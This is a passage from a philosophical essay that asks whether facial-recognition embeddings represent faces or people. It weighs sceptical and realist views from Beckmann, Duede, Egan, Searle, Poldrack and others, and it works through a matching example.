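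The embedding could still be about either the look of a face or the person who has it. The look is the safer answer for the network on its own, because the network can respond to a person only through her appearance. When the embedding is part of a system that controls a door, there is a good case that it is about the person.

Neither answer makes the embedding about who is standing at the door. If a thief holds a printed photograph of Anna up to the camera, the system can correctly identify the face in the picture as Anna's and still let the thief in. To prevent this, the operator needs a separate check that a live face is in front of the camera.

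## Can these systems be explained without representations?

A sceptic can accept the results of every experiment on face embeddings and still deny that an embedding represents anything. On this view, the computer multiplies and adds numbers, and the result determines whether a door opens. Ramsey challenged others to say what a state does that makes it a representation and not just a link in a causal chain. Some philosophers think nothing inside a network meets this challenge, and others think the answer depends on what people find useful.

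### Habits instead of symbols

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) argue against the view that the mind works by manipulating symbols that stand for things in the outside world. They trace this view to the digital computer, where a programmer decides what a 1 in a given memory cell means. Nobody assigns meanings to the units between a neural network's input and output, yet the network still works. They think this should have made researchers doubt that thinking needs symbols, but many concluded instead that networks must learn symbols by themselves.

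Beckmann and colleagues see little evidence for that conclusion, because nobody has managed to break a network's activations down into a series of operations on symbols. They also consider the objection that engineers routinely and successfully use embeddings as representations. They answer that an embedding belongs to one picture rather than to a general property, that nobody can recover the picture exactly from it, and that it is a representation only for the engineer who uses it.

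The first two points prove little, since both are also true of the name "Anna" on a guest list. The third is more serious, but it doesn't fit a facial-recognition system very well. An engineer chose to compare embeddings, but the system itself compares them every time someone taps a badge, whether or not anyone interprets them.

Beckmann and colleagues draw on phenomenology instead of symbols. This branch of philosophy describes experience from the first-person point of view and sets aside the question of whether an outside world exists. One of their examples, from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, is a blind man who is used to his cane. He feels the kerb at the cane's tip because habit has made it unnecessary to work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand and then infer the kerb's shape.

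On this view, experiences settle into habits, like sediment at the bottom of a liquid. Beckmann and colleagues compare this to training, which adjusts the network's weights without storing each example, although some image generators do reproduce training pictures. They say training gives the network an "optimal grip" on its data, another phrase from phenomenology, for the adjustment that lets a person act with confidence.

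Merleau-Ponty observed that an upside-down face looks monstrous after a while, with a mouth in its forehead and eyes moving below. People have little practice with such faces. According to Beckmann and colleagues, a network trained only on upright faces would fail on inverted ones too, whereas a system that had translated the face into symbols could simply undo the rotation.

This is a good argument against inner descriptions that come with a general rule for rotating things, but it doesn't show that the network represents nothing. For a child who can read only upright print, the letters still stand for sounds. Dretske and Shea don't require representations to be symbols that a programmer could have assigned, so most of the argument doesn't apply to their theories.

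In a large concession at the end, Beckmann and colleagues would let a researcher use their framework for learning in lived experience, such as learning to drive, and the representational one for learning in the physical world, such as perceiving a wavelength. A face network takes in numbers from a camera, and nobody has shown that it has any experience, so the representational framework seems to apply to it.

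### Does a network represent only as a whole?

A more limited doubt is whether anyone can divide a network into parts that each represent something. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) separates two meanings of "represent". In neuroscience and AI research, a representation is often an inner state that helps to accomplish some goal, and Duede thinks networks trivially have such states. Philosophers of science ask instead whether a model corresponds to the thing it models. Duede argues that a network does represent in this second sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for states of a real system. It is harder to determine how much of the network between input and output also corresponds to something.

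His two comparisons show the range of possible answers. In a simple statistical formula, nearly every variable corresponds to something a researcher has observed:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each term in a linear regression can stand for something. If y is a person's weight and x₁ is her height, β₁ is the number of extra kilograms that go with each extra centimetre, and ε is whatever the formula misses. At the other extreme, physicists have simulated flowing liquids with points on a flat grid that change in discrete time steps. The simulation gets the large-scale flow right, but it would be a serious mistake to take the grid as a description of water. Duede thinks the evidence only justifies treating networks like the grid.

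He rejects each of the usual reasons for expecting more. Networks have layers, as the visual cortex does, but the brain also sends a great deal of information backwards, which these networks don't. A heat map may suggest that a network recognises an eagle by its beak and eyes when it is using the blurred background typical of wildlife photographs. Later layers are calculated from earlier ones, but that doesn't show that they represent the same things. A photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, and it takes a further argument to show that it represents the orchard.

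Researchers often reply that the contents are there but spread over many units. Duede considers the extreme version, in which every weight helps to represent everything, so "only the entire function can be said to represent any particular content". Changing one weight, adding one training picture or retraining the network would then alter what every unit contributes, and there would be no reason to expect a unit to have a stable meaning of its own. Duede thinks this follows from full distribution, but he concludes only that nobody has given good general grounds for assigning meanings to units or layers.

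Some units have well-supported descriptions, such as the curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand, but a few such units don't refute a general claim. The bigger gap in the argument is that it overlooks the many possibilities between a single unit and the whole network. For example, rotating the whole embedding space changes the individual units but preserves the relations among embeddings.

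Researchers already look for such intermediate parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) agrees that units and filters often fail to match meaningful roles, and says researchers have responded by looking for more distributed or coarser parts. Rabiza (2024) holds that explaining an opaque AI system means identifying the mechanisms behind its decisions. The parts needn't all be of one type. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, just as a language contains both names and whole sentences.

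Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is as sceptical as Duede about using ordinary networks as scientific models, and in one respect more so. Scientists learn about a bridge from a scale model because they know which part of the model stands for which part of the bridge. With a network, they usually just read off the answer. Even a successful probe or intervention shows only that the network uses some information, and doesn't give people a model of the world they can reason with.

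But Kieval adds that the network itself uses its learned representations, since each layer puts the data into a form that is easier for the next layer to process. Beckmann and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, accepting that embeddings can be representations for the engineer but not for the network. Kieval seems closer to the truth about face recognition. Hardly anyone could learn anything from looking at an embedding's 512 numbers, but the matching calculation works only because of how those numbers are arranged. If Kieval is right, Duede's doubts about networks as scientific models leave open whether an embedding represents a face within the system that uses it.

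### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that the brain contains real vehicles but denies that their content is part of the scientific explanation. Her account uses two mappings, as Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. The first identifies which physical states are vehicles, and the second connects the vehicles to a mathematical function. In a facial-recognition system, the first would map voltages in a chip to activations, and the second would map activations to the calculation of embeddings and their similarity.

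Theorists may say that a structure represents an edge, but Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, calls this a gloss on a purely causal account. Theorists justify the gloss partly by its usefulness, such as in letting people judge whether a state is accurate. *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) presents Egan's view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that talk of representation is a useful fiction.

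Egan's account easily explains the celebrity-double game, where the same embedding seemed to be about a look rather than a person. People use the same calculation for different purposes, so they describe it differently.

Mace and Roskies call the two halves of Egan's view "uneasy bedfellows". One reason is that researchers seem to choose vehicles with content in mind. They study a chip's activations and ignore its temperature because the activations carry information about the picture. If content depends on the researcher's interests, the choice of vehicles may depend on them too. Egan could answer that the mathematics determines the choice, because the temperature plays no part in computing a cosine. That answer works for a network whose program is known, but in a brain, researchers first have to discover the calculation, often by asking what the cells respond to.

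In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta objects to Egan's inference about what is real. If scientists decide in advance that explanations may mention only causal processes, the absence of content from their explanations can't show that content is less real than those processes. The objection is fair, but removing a reason to doubt that content is real doesn't give us a reason to believe it is.

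### Does the computation need an observer too?

Egan takes the calculation to be a fact about the system, but John Searle doesn't grant even that. He had famously argued that someone could follow a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He held that a program is defined by its form alone, while minds have content of their own. Searle later turned to computation itself in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, arguing that physics describes voltages and that a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) stresses the difference between the earlier claim, that a machine's symbols don't fix their own meaning, and the later one, that the machine may not really have symbols.

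*Searle's Argument* lays out one argument for the second claim. A program can run on many different materials. If that means it can run on any material, then anything can be viewed as a computer. Being a computer would then not be a physical property, and the brain would be a computer only to someone who views it as one.

The move from "many" to "any" is weak. Suppose someone pairs the successive states of the molecules in a wall with the steps of matching Anna's photograph to her template. That person has to draw up the list afterwards, and it works for only one photograph. If Maria's photograph replaces Anna's, the voltages in the chip change as the program specifies, but the wall does not respond to the change. Requiring the pairing to hold for other inputs also excludes the wall.

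Preston explains that Searle didn't think a stricter definition would help, because he thought the more fundamental problem was that computation is defined in terms of symbols, and whether something is a symbol depends on an observer. Searle is right that a voltage's physical properties don't determine whether it counts as 1 or 0. But if engineers swapped the two labels throughout their description of the chip, the door would still open for the same people. Neither the causal chain from the camera to the lock nor the training that produced the weights depends on the labels.

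A realist like Shea can base an account of content on these causes and this history. Searle thinks only minds have real meaning, so he would probably reply that the causes and history aren't enough to produce it. Experiments on a face network couldn't settle that disagreement.

### The argument from success

In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) starts from the fact that networks work and asks how a system could learn to name what is in a picture by trial and error, remembering the right answer for each picture. With a single greyscale pixel, it would have to learn 256 cases. With two pixels there are 65,536, and each further pixel multiplies the number by 256, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Memorising answers also would not help the system with a new picture, even one of the same scene shifted by three pixels.

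Current networks have far too few weights to store an answer for each possible picture, yet they can classify new ones. Poldrack tested two systems on a photograph of his cat wearing a hat. A well-regarded network from 2014 gave a 19 percent probability of a Siamese cat and 10 percent of a bath towel. A tool from 2019 gave a 99.5 percent probability of a cat, although it had almost certainly never been trained on a picture of a cat in a hat.

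Poldrack's explanation is that the networks' design and training fit the structure of the world. Nearby points in a scene tend to be related, large things consist of smaller things, and an object remains the same object when it moves a little. A network that builds on these regularities has much less to learn. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world. Since these states also help produce behaviour, he thinks they meet Ramsey's demand.

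The argument makes a strong case that explaining success on new pictures requires mentioning the world as well as the numbers. It is harder to show that fitting the world amounts to representing it, since a bird's wing fits the air without representing it. Poldrack himself says that cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar but are only receptors. He thinks vision is different because its layers mirror the way the visual world is built up from parts. This answers the objection to the extent that later layers use that structure, as they do when a unit for cars combines windows above with wheels below.

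Poldrack also answers the disjunction problem, here the worry that when a network labels an altered panda a gibbon, the label may simply mean "gibbon or altered panda" and so be correct. He replies that people know they trained the network to classify objects correctly, so the label is an error. Duede cites similar pictures as evidence that a network's parts lack the meanings researchers give them. Both could be right, because an output can be wrong by the standard the training goal sets even if no single unit inside the network has a clear meaning.

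### A stranger from the front and from the side

Suppose a face network receives two photographs of a woman who wasn't in its training set, one from the front and one in profile, and the system matches them. A purely mathematical explanation would be:

a = f(x) and b = f(x′)

cos(a, b) = 0.52, and 0.52 ≥ 0.40, so the output is "match"

x and x′ are the two photographs, f is the whole calculation with its trained weights, and a and b are the embeddings. The similarity score and the threshold of 0.40 are invented for the example. The rest of the explanation is how training produced the weights.

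This is a complete account of what the computer did. Anyone with the weights could repeat the calculation for any other pair of photographs and get the result.

The representational explanation is that both embeddings represent the look of the same face. Turning her head changed nearly every pixel but not the shape of her nose or jaw. Training on people's identities made the network respond to properties that stay the same when a head turns. The system finds a match because the embeddings it compares record those properties.

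The formula can't predict anything without the pixels, but this second, representational explanation applies to photographs that nobody has taken yet. It predicts that a picture of the woman in dimmer light will probably match, that her sister's might, and that a mask will make matching harder. It also predicts that changing the facial shape recorded in the embedding will affect matching more than changing the head angle.

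A sceptic can reasonably reply that all these predictions follow from the claim that the embedding depends strongly on the shape of the face and weakly on the angle of the head. We can accept that claim without assuming that the embedding is *about* faces, just as we can accept that a tree's rings depend on its age without assuming that they are about its age.

Mistakes are harder to describe without content, because calling something a mistake requires a standard that the system failed to meet. Suppose the woman has changed her hair, the similarity comes out at 0.31, and the system rejects the pair. The computer performed this calculation as correctly as the other one, so the mathematical description doesn't identify a mistake. Neither does the statement about what the embedding depends on, since the embedding simply depends on hair too.

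Egan would say that people supply the standard for a correct match because they want the door to open for the right person. Shea can say that training had already set the standard by repeatedly correcting the network for separating photographs of the same person. That history explains why the network can match photographs of people who weren't in its training data at all. On this account, the standard that makes the rejection wrong also helps explain the network's successes, so it is more than a comment people add afterwards.

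Shea's reading has the stronger case, at least for what the network was trained to do, but it is a more modest claim than it sounds. Saying that the embedding represents a face connects three facts: what the network was trained to do, what the embedding varies with, and what the comparison uses. Someone could state these facts without the word "represents", but they would still need all three to understand the failure, and the formula alone contains none of them.

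The difference matters to an engineer who wants to fix the system. From the formula, she knows only that the similarity is 0.31 and must be at least 0.40 for a match. She could lower the threshold to 0.30, but that would also let in more strangers. If she knows that the embedding treats the woman's hair as part of her face, she has a reason to train the network on photos of the same people with different haircuts.
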